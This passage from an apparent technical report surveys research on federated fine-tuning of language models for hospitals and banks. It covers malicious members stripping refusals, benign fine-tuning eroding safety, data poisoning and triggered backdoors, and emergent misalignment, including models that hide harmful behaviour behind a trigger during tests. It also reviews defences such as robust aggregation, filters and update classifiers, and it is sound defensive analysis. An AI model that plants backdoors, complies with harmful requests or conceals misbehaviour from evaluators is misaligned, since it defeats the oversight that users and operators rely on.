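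Witt and colleagues tested the new rule on a federation in which one member reversed its directions. An older rule paid that member in full even though the member damaged the shared model, while the new rule paid it less than the other members. They also applied the method to language-model adapters, but not to banks.

The guarantee requires more than half of the members to be honest, which a federation of large banks might reasonably expect. It also assumes that each member cares only about its reward minus the cost of its effort, which suits banks poorly. A rival bank may gain more from weakening its competitors' fraud detection than it loses in reward. It could also train honestly on almost everything and mislead the model about one narrow type of payment. Its directions would then match the others' on most parameters, and it would keep most of its reward. The rule also conflicts with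 ordinary secure aggregation, as does the weighting in Fed-MedLoRA+.

### Fraudsters who adapt to the model

Unlike disease, fraud changes in response to detection software, because criminals notice which payments go through and alter the next ones. A model trained on last year's frauds may therefore score well on a test made from those frauds and still miss current ones. Swift's trial measured detection of known frauds in artificial data, so it could not show how well the model would work once criminals began to respond to it.

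Federated training can help banks detect a new fraud scheme before it reaches them. The first bank targeted can label the payments as fraud and train on them, and the next training round will update the model that all the members share. Dave and Santhanagopalan list this faster adaptation among the benefits they expect. Its speed depends on how often the members train and how soon the first bank recognises the fraud, which may be only when a victim complains.

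A shared model also makes it easier for criminals to repeat the same fraud at several banks. When each bank has its own detector, someone who finds a type of payment that one bank overlooks has to start again at the next. If 13 banks use the same model with similar settings, a gap at one is likely to exist at all of them. Insiders add to the risk because each bank holds a complete copy of the model. An outsider has to test it with real payments, which cost money and may attract attention, while an employee with access to the copy could test any number of invented payments unseen. Banks can reduce the risk by keeping private checks alongside the shared model, though this duplicates some work.

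Fraudsters can also probe language models. Taiwan's alliance plans to introduce an AI agent in early 2027, built on its model and intended partly for customer service. A fraudster could try many wordings of the same request on such an agent at one institution, then try the successful ones at other institutions that use the model.

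## Members whose training data contains harmful answers

A language model that hospitals or banks fine-tune together can stop refusing dangerous requests even when every member is honest. Fine-tuning on harmless examples sometimes has this effect, and members may also have harmful text in their data without knowing it. A saboteur can use fine-tuning to weaken refusals on purpose, and an aggregator that receives only model updates may have difficulty telling sabotage from accident.

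### Refusals lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in the Fed-MedLoRA experiments, normally complies with 0.7% of harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-16 adapter for it, using 200 steps on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The model then complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, depending on the dataset and the random seed. One tuned version answered a request for help robbing a bank, although nothing in the training examples condoned robbery.

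Compliance depended heavily on the kind of training data. The same training on MedQA questions or maths problems left the model's compliance between 0.3% and 1.4%. Across eight models and 138 tuned versions, MedQA never raised compliance by ten points or more. This suggests that a narrow task with fixed-form answers, such as extracting drugs from notes, may leave refusals mostly intact. An assistant that answers nurses' or customers' questions, however, learns from free-form replies, which resemble the datasets that raised compliance. Runs that differed only in their random seed also typically differed by 5 points in compliance, and in one case by 26, so a good result for one adapter is weak evidence about the next.

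Cao, Lyu and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. On each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and then applied it to the tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe still worked almost perfectly in all 138 tuned versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The signal had faded by the point just before the answer began, where the probe typically missed 39% of harmful requests in versions with weakened refusals. The models still carried the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less often, so repairing them does not require teaching the distinction from scratch.

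Medical models have mostly proved less safe than the general models they were tuned from. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese multi-turn test of medical safety, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 for safety and its medical fine-tune, II-Medical-8B, scored 4.50. II-Medical-8B did best on both medical tasks in Sherpa.ai's benchmark. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) also compared Qwen3-8B with a medically tuned version and found the tuned version worse on every safety measure.

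Medical fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their base models, but UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model. The result for MedGemma, which the NCI's cancer centres are adapting, depended on the model's size.

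In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) found smaller changes in models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters. Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 4.3% after training on financial data and 11.8% after training on medical data. The medical data was mostly MedQA, which had done little harm in the other study. Paramkusham trained on roughly 18 times as many examples, counting repeats. This may explain the difference, although the models also differed.

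Some published models are much less safe. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a publicly available finance version of Gemma-2 9B. It complied with 72% of 142 harmful requests about finance and 21% of 100 general harmful requests. A medical version of Llama 2 complied with 29% of the harmful medical requests but none of the general ones. These scores are for the fine-tuned models and do not measure how much of the problem fine-tuning caused.

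None of this work used a federation. But averaging across members is unlikely to cancel the effect, because members who all train on ordinary questions and helpful answers shift the model in a similar direction.

### Harmful text that members have not noticed

Real records contain worse material than public training sets. A bank's chat logs may include abuse or an employee's suggestion for getting round a check, and a hospital's messages may include advice that was wrong when written. *FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unintended data poisoning" for cases where members train on harmful text without knowing it is there.

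In *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, Noh and Baek (2025) simulated 20 members with 1,000 examples each, about 30% of them harmful. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 50 rounds with five members per round. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell from 99.6% to 72.5%. Its general helpfulness score also fell, from 6.8 to 2.7 out of 10, so in this case the members would have noticed that something was wrong.

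The harmful examples came from a dataset of sensitive questions, and many expressed biased or inflammatory opinions, for example by telling someone how to vote. Thirty per cent is also a high share of harmful examples for a hospital's or bank's records. The experiment shows that honest members can damage a shared model, but it does not estimate how often they will.

### Three malicious members out of ten

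Ye and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a deliberate attack on the safety alignment of a federated language model. Each attacker was a member that controlled only its own training data. It trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then returned its update as usual.

Seven honest members and three malicious ones held 500 examples each. They trained adapters for Llama 2 7B over 100 rounds, and the aggregator picked three members at random for each round. There are 120 ways to choose three members from ten, and 35 of them contain only honest members. The chance that a round included at least one malicious member was therefore

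1 − 35/120 = 0.71

The researchers tested the finished model on AdvBench, a list of 520 openly harmful requests, and scored the answers on two measures where higher is better. *Rule* is the percentage of answers counted as refusals because they contain set phrases, such as "I cannot". *MD-Judge* is a language model trained to classify each answer as safe or unsafe given the request, and its score is the percentage classified as safe.

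The rule can easily misclassify answers. Paramkusham used a similar phrase search and found that it missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. One model appeared to comply with 70% of harmful requests, but the corrected figure was 10%.

The table gives Ye and colleagues' main results, including those for the defences. Helpfulness is scored out of 10 on answers to ordinary questions.

| Training | Rule | MD-Judge | Helpfulness |
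|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FedAvg, no malicious members | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| FedAvg, three malicious members | 49.81 | 25.96 | 4.14 |
| Krum, the best robust rule by MD-Judge | 55.38 | 27.88 | 4.16 |
| Retraining on an existing dataset | 68.65 | 44.23 | 4.11 |
| Retraining on examples from another model | 77.31 | 84.23 | 4.23 |
| Retraining on the model's own examples | 62.69 | 72.88 | 3.73 |

The attack cut the number of safe answers from 344 to 135 and left helpfulness almost unchanged, so members who tried the model on everyday questions would have seen nothing wrong. With a different set of harmful examples, the model's MD-Judge score fell to 11.35.

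Ye and colleagues started from the pre-trained Llama 2, which had not yet had Meta's safety training for chat, so the attack may have worked more by keeping the model from learning to refuse than by removing existing refusals. Later work shows that models with full safety training are vulnerable too. In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) began with four such models that each gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of harmful requests. After 20 rounds with malicious members, the figure exceeded 70% in most of their tests with LoRA.

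*Safe-FedLLM* repeated the experiment in January 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B. Its MD-Judge score fell from 75.77 to 20.77 with two malicious members out of ten, and to 14.81 with three. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell less, from 96.15 to 66.92 with two malicious members and 44.23 with three. The starting model therefore affects how far the score falls, but neither model was safe.

### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces FedAvg with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. The simplest rule takes the median of each parameter. In the earlier example where hospital D returned 8.0 and the others returned 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, the median is 0.20, so D's value has no effect. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the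 updates that stand out in that direction.

These aggregation rules work well against extreme values, but a member that trains normally on harmful answers sends no such values. Ye and colleagues tried six rules. Krum was the best by MD-Judge, but the model trained with it gave only ten more safe answers out of 520 than the model trained with FedAvg. In a separate run with four malicious members, Krum gave two honest members no weight.

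Random selection made the task harder than it would be in most hospital or bank federations. In 22 of the 120 possible selections (18%), at least two of the three chosen members were malicious, and a rule based on the majority then helps the attackers. Li, Ngai and colleagues avoided this by having all 15 members, three of them malicious, train in every round. They used Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that received harmful answers. Before training, it was 1.3%.

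| Combining rule | Honest members hold MedQA | Honest members hold maths | Half hold each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

ClippedClustering shrinks large updates, groups the updates by similarity and keeps the largest group. It stopped the attack when the honest members held similar data but failed when they did not, presumably because the malicious updates no longer stood out. A cancer centre and a children's hospital differ less than medicine and mathematics do, so it is hard to say which case a real federation would resemble, and its members could not easily find out.

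With plain averaging, accuracy on MedQA rose from 56.9% to 64.5% during the attack, so a consortium that tracked only medical accuracy would have considered the project a success.

### Retraining the combined model

Ye and colleagues proposed a defence in which the aggregator fine-tunes the combined adapter on 1,000 examples of its own after the last round, without trying to identify the malicious members. Some examples pair ordinary questions with helpful answers, and others pair harmful requests with safe answers. When another language model wrote these examples, the MD-Judge score rose from 25.96 to 84.23, compared with 66.15 for the federation without attackers. The method worked about as well with 50 and 100 members. It also helped when no members were malicious, raising the score from 43.27 to 74.62 in one test.

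The result depends heavily on the examples. When the aggregator took them from an existing dataset, the score reached only 44.23. When Paramkusham mixed responses from a human-preference dataset into medical training as safety data, the share of harmful requests that Gemma-2 2B failed to refuse rose by a further 45 points. Most of those responses were helpful answers rather than refusals, so they probably taught the model to comply.

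Expelling malicious members does not undo the damage they have done. In another experiment by Li, Ngai and colleagues, three malicious members took part in the early rounds and then left, while nine honest members went on training with MedQA. Attack success hardly changed after the malicious members had gone. Members with safe examples then trained alone for the last few rounds, which brought attack success below 10% but lowered the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.2 3B, by up to 3% on MedQA and 20% on mathematics.

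The score of 84.23 may also not reflect how the model handles questions that look harmless, because the retraining examples and the AdvBench requests are both about openly dangerous information. A model can pass AdvBench and still give a bad answer to a nurse's question about a dose. A hospital could also weaken the refusals again by fine-tuning the finished model on its own records.

Chhabra and colleagues propose a repair method, SPECTRA, that requires no training. It takes the internal direction that the original model uses to refuse requests and strengthens it in the tuned model's parameters, mainly for harmful inputs. SPECTRA cut the finance Gemma-2's compliance with harmful finance requests from 72% to 7%, and unnecessary refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 1.3 percentage points. It had much less effect on a finance version of Llama 2, where compliance fell from 8.5% to 7.0%.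 Each model needed its own settings, and they did not test the method on a deliberately poisoned federated model.

### Filtering examples and constitutional AI

In a federation, a filter that removes harmful examples before training has to run at each member, because members don't share their data. Noh and Baek used Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe. As supplied, it caught 0.5% of the harmful examples. After they tuned it on 20,000 labelled examples from the same source as the members' data, it caught 73.7%.

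Even after tuning, only 56.7% of the examples the filter flagged were harmful. For a member with 300 harmful examples out of 1,000, the filter would remove about 221 harmful examples and 169 acceptable ones. About 79 harmful examples would remain among the 610 left, or 13%. The share of harmful requests that the shared model handled safely rose from 72.5% to 81.2%, a modest gain for a filter that needed thousands of labels. A hospital would need clinicians to produce similar labels, because a general safety filter is unlikely to flag a wrong dose in a polite sentence.

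Banks may find a suitable filter sooner. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that detects breaches of financial rules. Its F1 scores were 89.39 out of 100 for money laundering and illegal finance, and 88.76 for violations of consumer rights. It did worse than the best general filters on ordinary safety tests, so a bank might want to run it alongside a general filter.

In FedDetox, each member uses a small classifier, which learned from Llama Guard 3, to flag harmful examples. Instead of discarding them, the member trains the model to prefer a standard refusal to the original harmful answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with ten members and data that were 40% harmful. With the filter, 14% of AdvBench attacks succeeded. Without it, a more persistent attack that rewrites its requests succeeded 77% of the time. Because the tests differ, the gap between these figures does not measure the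 filter's benefit.

Filters have two weaknesses that better accuracy would not fix. A malicious member can switch off its filter, and the aggregator would not detect this. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, as the MedQA and instruction experiments showed, and a filter that looks for harmful content would not remove them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that 100 such examples can severely damage a model's safety.

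Constitutional AI works on the shared model, so it does not depend on the members. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer against a written principle and writes a better one. Further training teaches it to prefer the revised answer. Noh and Baek had the aggregator do this at the end of each round, which took about three minutes on four data-centre processors. The share of harmful requests handled safely reached 96.2%, and helpfulness recovered from 2.7 to 5.8. Adding the filter raised the share handled safely only to 96.3%. Like retraining at the end, this method requires members to trust the aggregator with the model's behaviour. Noh and Baek drew the prompts for this training from the same dataset as the harmful examples, which probably improved the results.

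### A classifier for malicious updates

*Safe-FedLLM* tries to recognise malicious updates before they enter the average. Its designers first simulated honest and malicious members and labelled the resulting updates. They then trained a simple classifier on the changes to the adapter's B matrices in the model's first layer. For an update x, scaled to a standard length, the classifier computes

s = σ(a·x + c)

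The function σ turns any number into a probability, and training sets a and c. An update counts as malicious if s is at least 0.8.

The system comes in three versions. One checks the member's update after every local training step, and another checks only the final update. In the third, each member also trains a "shadow" adapter that is inspected but never enters the shared model. If the classifier flags a fraction ρ of the shadow adapter's steps, the aggregator multiplies the member's weight by (1 − ρ)⁷, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The factor is 0.48 if a tenth of the steps are flagged and less than 0.01 if half are.

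The table gives MD-Judge scores with three malicious members out of ten, except in the first row.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| FedAvg, no malicious members | 75.77 | 96.15 |
| FedAvg | 14.81 | 44.23 |
| Best of seven robust rules | 20.58 | 67.12 |
| Classifier, every step | 76.35 | 58.46 |
| Classifier, final update | 65.96 | 56.73 |
| Classifier, shadow adapter | 77.12 | 96.92 |

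The shadow version restored safety on both models, and on Llama it still scored 75.38 when half the members were malicious. The other two versions also worked well on Llama. On Qwen, those two did worse than the robust rule DnC in this test but beat it with each of the three other combinations of honest and harmful training data.

These results seem to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found malicious updates indistinguishable from honest ones, but the two studies tested different things. Ye and colleagues measured how similar whole updates were to one another and saw no separate group of attackers. The classifier had labelled examples, so it could learn which small differences to look for.

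A simplified calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose an update contains 10,000 numbers, each of which varies between honest members with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful training shifts just one of them by 4. The squared distance between two honest updates is about 20,000, give or take 280. Between an honest and a malicious update it is about 20,016, a difference too small to detect by comparing distances. Someone who knows which number to check will see a difference of four standard deviations.

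Timing may also matter. Ye and colleagues compared updates in round 100, whereas the classifier learned from the first ten rounds. *Safe-FedLLM* reports that the versions without a shadow adapter became less precise as training went on and the shared model changed. These versions therefore stop revising each member's score after round 20, so an honest hospital with a bad score at that point keeps it until training ends.

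The classifier must be trained on labelled attacks, which is a demanding requirement. *Safe-FedLLM* excluded overlapping examples but took its training and test data from the same four datasets, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the datasets apart. A saboteur in a hospital would use different material, and real clinical notes would look different from the public chats that stood in for honest data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) raises a deeper problem by arguing that harmful examples and some harmless ones teach the same change, from refusing to complying. It weakened the safety of three models with a dataset that contained no harmful answers. A classifier might miss an update trained on such data, or flag an honest member that had sent one by accident.

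The most successful version also relies on the members' honesty. Each member trains its own shadow adapter, and the aggregator cannot confirm that the shadow and the real update came from the same data. The check on the final update avoids this problem because it examines what enters the average, but it was less accurate. In one test with two malicious members out of ten, it wrongly flagged 13% of honest updates. *Safe-FedLLM* does not test a member that knows about the classifier and adapts to it.

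Each model needs its own classifier, because different models produce different patterns of updates. The adapters must also start from the same random values that the designers used when they trained the classifier. A consortium that replaces its base model every year would have to simulate the attacks and train a new classifier each time.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does not need labelled examples of attacks. Its aggregator looks at the parameters that rescale signals between a model's layers, compares each member's changes with a record of all members' past changes, and drops the group of members that deviates more. The method worked when up to 40% of 200 members trained on corrupted text. But these members trained whole models from scratch, and the attack made the text wrong rather than dangerous. Standard LoRA adapters leave the rescaling parameters fixed, so in a system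 like Fed-MedLoRA there would be no changes to compare. The method also assumes that attackers do not imitate honest updates.

### One bad member in a consortium of four

Most of these experiments used at least ten members, but a group of hospitals or banks may have only four. If all four hold equal amounts of data and train in every round, one malicious member supplies 25% of every average. In the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, malicious members supplied a mean of 20% or 30%, and the MD-Judge score fell to 20.77 and 14.81, respectively. One malicious member in four is therefore roughly as serious as these attacks, which removed most of the model's safe answers.

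The harm a member can do depends partly on its share of the data. In the earlier example, hospital A held half the notes and D only 5%. An attack from A would be worse than anything in these studies, whereas D would have less influence, provided that it reported its number of notes truthfully. Even a small share can do harm, as Li, Ngai and colleagues saw attack success rise substantially with one malicious member among 15.

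Robust aggregation has few updates to compare in such a small group. Krum is guaranteed to tolerate one bad member only if the group has at least five members. Any rule that drops the most unusual update will discard a hospital's entire contribution, and if every member is honest, that may be the hospital with the rarest patients. If two members look unusual, there is no clear majority to compare them with.

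One advantage of a small consortium is that it can examine every member. The aggregator could load each member's adapter into the model separately and ask it the 520 AdvBench requests, along with harmful questions from medicine or finance. Four members would produce 2,080 answers to the AdvBench requests per round, which an automatic judge can score quickly. This test would need no labelled attacks and would catch careless members as well as malicious ones. None of the defence studies above tried it, and it could still miss a backdoor and would not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

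The consortium would also need a way to recover after a failed test, since the damage stays in the shared model even after the member that caused it leaves. Saving the shared model after every round would let the aggregator return to the last version that passed and repeat the later rounds without the suspect update.

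## Insiders who plant false facts or hidden triggers

A model can pass a test like AdvBench and still contain a false fact or a backdoor. Two insiders are well placed to plant these faults. An employee can alter the records that an honest hospital or bank trains on, and the aggregator can alter the shared model after every member has finished its work.

### How often staff misuse their access

Deliberate misuse makes up a small share of reported data breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers the year to October 2025, attributes 3% of breaches to "privilege misuse", in which people abuse access they legitimately hold. The share was 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in the 2024 edition. The decline does not prove that misuse is becoming rarer, because system intrusion grew from 36% to 61% of breaches over the same editions, which reduced other shares.

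Becker's Hospital Review reports 1,438 healthcare breaches and attributes 81% of them to system intrusion, errors and social engineering. Misuse therefore accounts for at most 19%, and probably much less, since the remainder also includes attacks on web applications. For finance and insurance, American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks* reports 3,809 security incidents, and says outside vendors were involved in 34% of the sector's breaches. Across all industries, Verizon found that insiders were involved in 12% of breaches in North America and 20% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but these figures include honest mistakes.

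These figures mainly measure leaks. Of the 1,492 healthcare incidents in Verizon's data, 1,438 were confirmed disclosures, according to The HIPAA Journal. An employee who changes training records discloses nothing, so the change would not count as a breach even if someone noticed it. The statistics show that some staff abuse their access, but not how often anyone poisons a model.

Most misuse is also less malicious than sabotage. Verizon classed 82% of public-sector breaches involving misuse as mishandling of data, which includes convenient workarounds, and 18% as abuse of access, typically for personal gain. Bank employees have a clearer financial motive than most hospital staff, since they could profit from a fraud model that overlooks one kind of payment.

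### A small share of false medical text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues tested how much false training text it takes to make a medical model more harmful. They added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, according to NYU Langone. Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or one token (a word or part of a word) in 100,000, increased harmful completions by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

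The increase is modest, and the experiment concerned the text used in a model's initial training. A federation would inherit such damage from the model's supplier. An employee's records enter later, during fine-tuning, which uses far less data. While 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is a million tokens, 0.001% of the 100,000 notes in the earlier four-hospital example is a single note. The experiment therefore does not show that one false note could do the same harm.

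The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) used about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. One employee could plausibly write 250 notes. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which is simpler to learn than a believable medical falsehood.

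Ordinary benchmarks did not detect the poisoning in Alber and colleagues' experiment, because the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones. If a 1,000-question exam has five questions on the affected topic, getting all five wrong lowers a model's score by at most half a percentage point, which is within the normal variation between training runs. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes the same problem with fine-tuning, which is closer to the employee's position. Versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored close to clean versions on standard medical tests.

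TechSpot reports that Alber and colleagues could not repair the damage with careful prompting or instruction tuning. Retraining did restore refusals in the experiments with malicious members, but it used examples of how to respond to a whole class of requests. Such examples would not identify which statement about which drug was false.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers with a program that picks out medical terms and compares the statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. In their test, the program caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The proportion of false alarms will be higher if harmful passages are rarer in practice than they were in the test.

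This check suits a federation because each hospital can run it locally, without knowing which member supplied the false text. It cannot verify statements the graph does not cover, such as those about a new drug or a hospital's own dosing rules. Banks have no comparable database of which payments are suspicious.

A second reader could also check the training records when there are few of them. Each member in the Fed-MedLoRA experiments trained on between 25 and 96 annotated documents, which a second clinician could read. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls expert screening of training data impractical because the datasets are enormous, which is true of the Pile but not of the data in those experiments. A hospital that trains on 50,000 notes could check only a sample.

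An employee who writes clinical notes may be able to manipulate a model without touching its training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns of instructions hidden in a note or web page that change a model's behaviour when it reads them. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, the article describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoning. However, poisoning can reach every member of a federation, while a hidden instruction affects only systems that read the document.

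### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it harmful in others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. When asked open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, the models gave harmful or hostile answers up to 40% of the time. More than 99% of the answers were coherent, so the models had not broken down. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and a rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it.

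In a later paper, *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues trained reasoning models on bad medical, legal and security advice and also observed broad harm. They could make the harm depend on a trigger, so the model behaved well in tests without it, which might be all a hospital or bank sees. In another later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

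None of these experiments used a federation. Turner and colleagues also trained on datasets made up entirely of bad advice, so their results are less relevant to an employee who spoils a few records in a large collection than to a member whose whole dataset is bad, for instance because of a careless supplier. The results still give hospitals a reason to test a medical model on subjects other than medicine, since a test confined to the training topic could miss changes in its other answers.

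### Poisoned examples scattered among honest members

Backdoors can work with a much smaller share of bad data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated ten members that followed the rules but had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from users or data vendors. The members trained rank-4 adapters for Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B on general-knowledge questions. When a trigger appeared, the backdoor made the model include a sentence with a malicious link in its answer.

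The trigger worked between 92.8% and 99.5% of the time when 10% of every member's examples were poisoned, and more than 70% of the time when 2% were. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the share of poisoned examples rose. Some triggers were common English words, so a user could set one off by accident.

How often the trigger worked depended on how many members held poisoned data. When one of ten members had a tenth of its examples poisoned, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. When four members did, it worked more than 60% of the time. Those four members' poisoned examples made up 4% of all the data, but poisoning just 2% was more effective when it was spread evenly across all ten members.

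Averaging explains why spreading helps the attacker. Each member's update contains some peculiarities of its own records, and if these are independent, averaging ten updates shrinks them by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A push that all ten members share does not shrink. Zhao, Hu and Liu measure this with a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. If Δ is the combined update and Δ_b is the part of it that points in the backdoor's direction, then

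BSNR = |Δ_b|² / |Δ − Δ_b|²

For example, if the part in the backdoor's direction has length 3 and the rest has length 4, the ratio is 9/16, or 0.56. An aggregator cannot use this ratio to detect a backdoor, because Zhao, Hu and Liu find the backdoor's direction by comparing affected members with clean ones, which requires already knowing where the poisoned data is.

A lone employee is therefore a limited threat to a large federation of equal members. A contractor who labels records for several hospitals, or a company that supplies them all with template text, could do more harm with less effort. The threat also depends on the size of the employee's hospital. In the earlier example, an employee who spoils a tenth of hospital A's notes affects 5% of the federation's data, while one who spoils a tenth of hospital D's notes affects 0.5%.

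The robust aggregation rules Krum and FreqFed kept attack success close to zero when fewer than half the members held poisoned data, but both failed when more than half did. FreqFed applies a frequency transform to the updates and looks for unusual patterns in the result. The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective", which fits only the results with more than half the members holding poisoned data.

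### Filtering examples by what they teach

When every member holds some poisoned data, there is no clean member for the aggregator to favour. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, therefore remove individual examples before training begins:

1. Each member works out how every one of its examples would change part of the adapter.
2. It converts these changes into frequencies, much as audio software splits a sound into low and high notes. A backdoor teaches the same response to many different inputs, which tends to show up at low frequencies.
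3. It groups similar examples and sends the aggregator the average of its largest group.
4. The aggregator groups these averages and returns the centre of the largest group as a guide to what clean data look like.
5. Each member regroups its examples with that guide included and trains only on those in the same group as the guide.

The main experiment used Vicuna-7B on four question-answering datasets, with 25 honest members who each had 10% of their examples poisoned. The table gives the range of attack success over four kinds of trigger. The last two columns show how much the filter reduces performance in a separate test without poisoned data. All figures are percentages.

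| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | With Krum | With ProtegoFed | Clean accuracy, no filter | Clean accuracy, ProtegoFed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebQA | 21.5–98.1 | 13.2–97.8 | 0 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| FreebaseQA | 48.0–99.9 | 13.2–97.6 | 0 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| CoQA | 96.8–99.8 | 96.0–99.2 | 0 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| NQ | 99.2–99.6 | 18.9–99.5 | 0 | 74.8 | 74.0 |

The filter found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced accuracy by less than one point. It took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time. When some members held mostly poisoned data, the filter found nearly all the poisoned examples with the shared guide, but only about half without it.

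These are the best results of any defence against scattered poisoning described here, but the planted behaviour was easy to recognise because every attack taught the model to add the same misleading sentence. A false dose for one drug, worded differently in each note, might not form a distinct group. In one variation, a single trigger led to four different outputs, and the filter's detection rate dropped to 62%. This test shows that the filter depends on repetition, but it leaves open whether a varied attack can succeed, because that backdoor hardly worked even without a defence.

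Hospitals have another reason to be cautious, because the filter also removes harmless examples. In the worst case in the main experiment, these were about a quarter of the examples removed. The filter keeps examples that resemble the majority, so it may remove records of a hospital's rarest patients. Losing the only notes about a rare reaction might matter more than losing a few trivia questions, and the loss would not show up in overall accuracy.

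Like the filters for harmful text, this one can catch bad records from an annotator but cannot stop an engineer from switching it off. In one test of ProtegoFed, 40% of members were malicious and skipped the filter. The attack succeeded about 40% of the time with ProtegoFed alone and never with FreqFed added, so a federation would want both.

### Members whose updates are too alike

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses malicious members, including those that deliberately amplify their updates. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, whereas FedGraph builds on the observation that attackers with a shared goal send updates that resemble one another more than honest members' updates do.

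The aggregator measures the similarity of each pair of updates by the angle between them and links the pairs that score above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. It then describes each member by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to everyone else. An algorithm groups members with similar numbers, and members outside the majority group get a weight of zero for that round.

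The tests used ten members, up to four of them malicious, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the range of attack success rates, in per cent, across the three models and five ways of planting the backdoor.

| Planted behaviour | FedAvg, no trigger | FedAvg, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complying with harmful requests | 28–64 | 28–57 | 0–14 | 0–21 |
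| Negative remarks about a target | 0–15 | 7–92 | 0–2 | 0–4 |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0–4 | 21–91 | 0–3 | 0–18 |
| Wrong sentiment label | 20–54 | 51–76 | 30–50 | 29–50 |

These results show attack success of up to 21% for harmful requests and 50% for sentiment labels, though Chen and colleagues summarise them as "below 10%". The 50% figure is less worrying because under FedGraph the model gave the wrong label about as often without the trigger as with it, which suggests that the backdoor was gone and the remaining errors were ordinary ones. In the top row, FedAvg models also complied with harmful requests whether or not the trigger appeared, so a normal safety test would have caught them.

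In a test on one task and one model, FedGraph identified 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly excluded 2.3% of honest ones. When members' data differed sharply, these figures worsened to 85.3% and 5.0%. For one attack, they were 56.3% and 15.0%. Real hospitals do differ, so the results with differing data may be the better guide.

It is impossible to judge from the published scores how much FedGraph reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as about 256,000 with FedAvg and 353 with FedGraph. Useful language models usually score in the single or double digits on ordinary text. FedGraph did better, but both models predict text so poorly that the comparison does not show that a good model would stay good. Chen and colleagues also tried adding strong noise to the updates, which blocked every backdoor in one set of tests but left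 the model producing nonsense.

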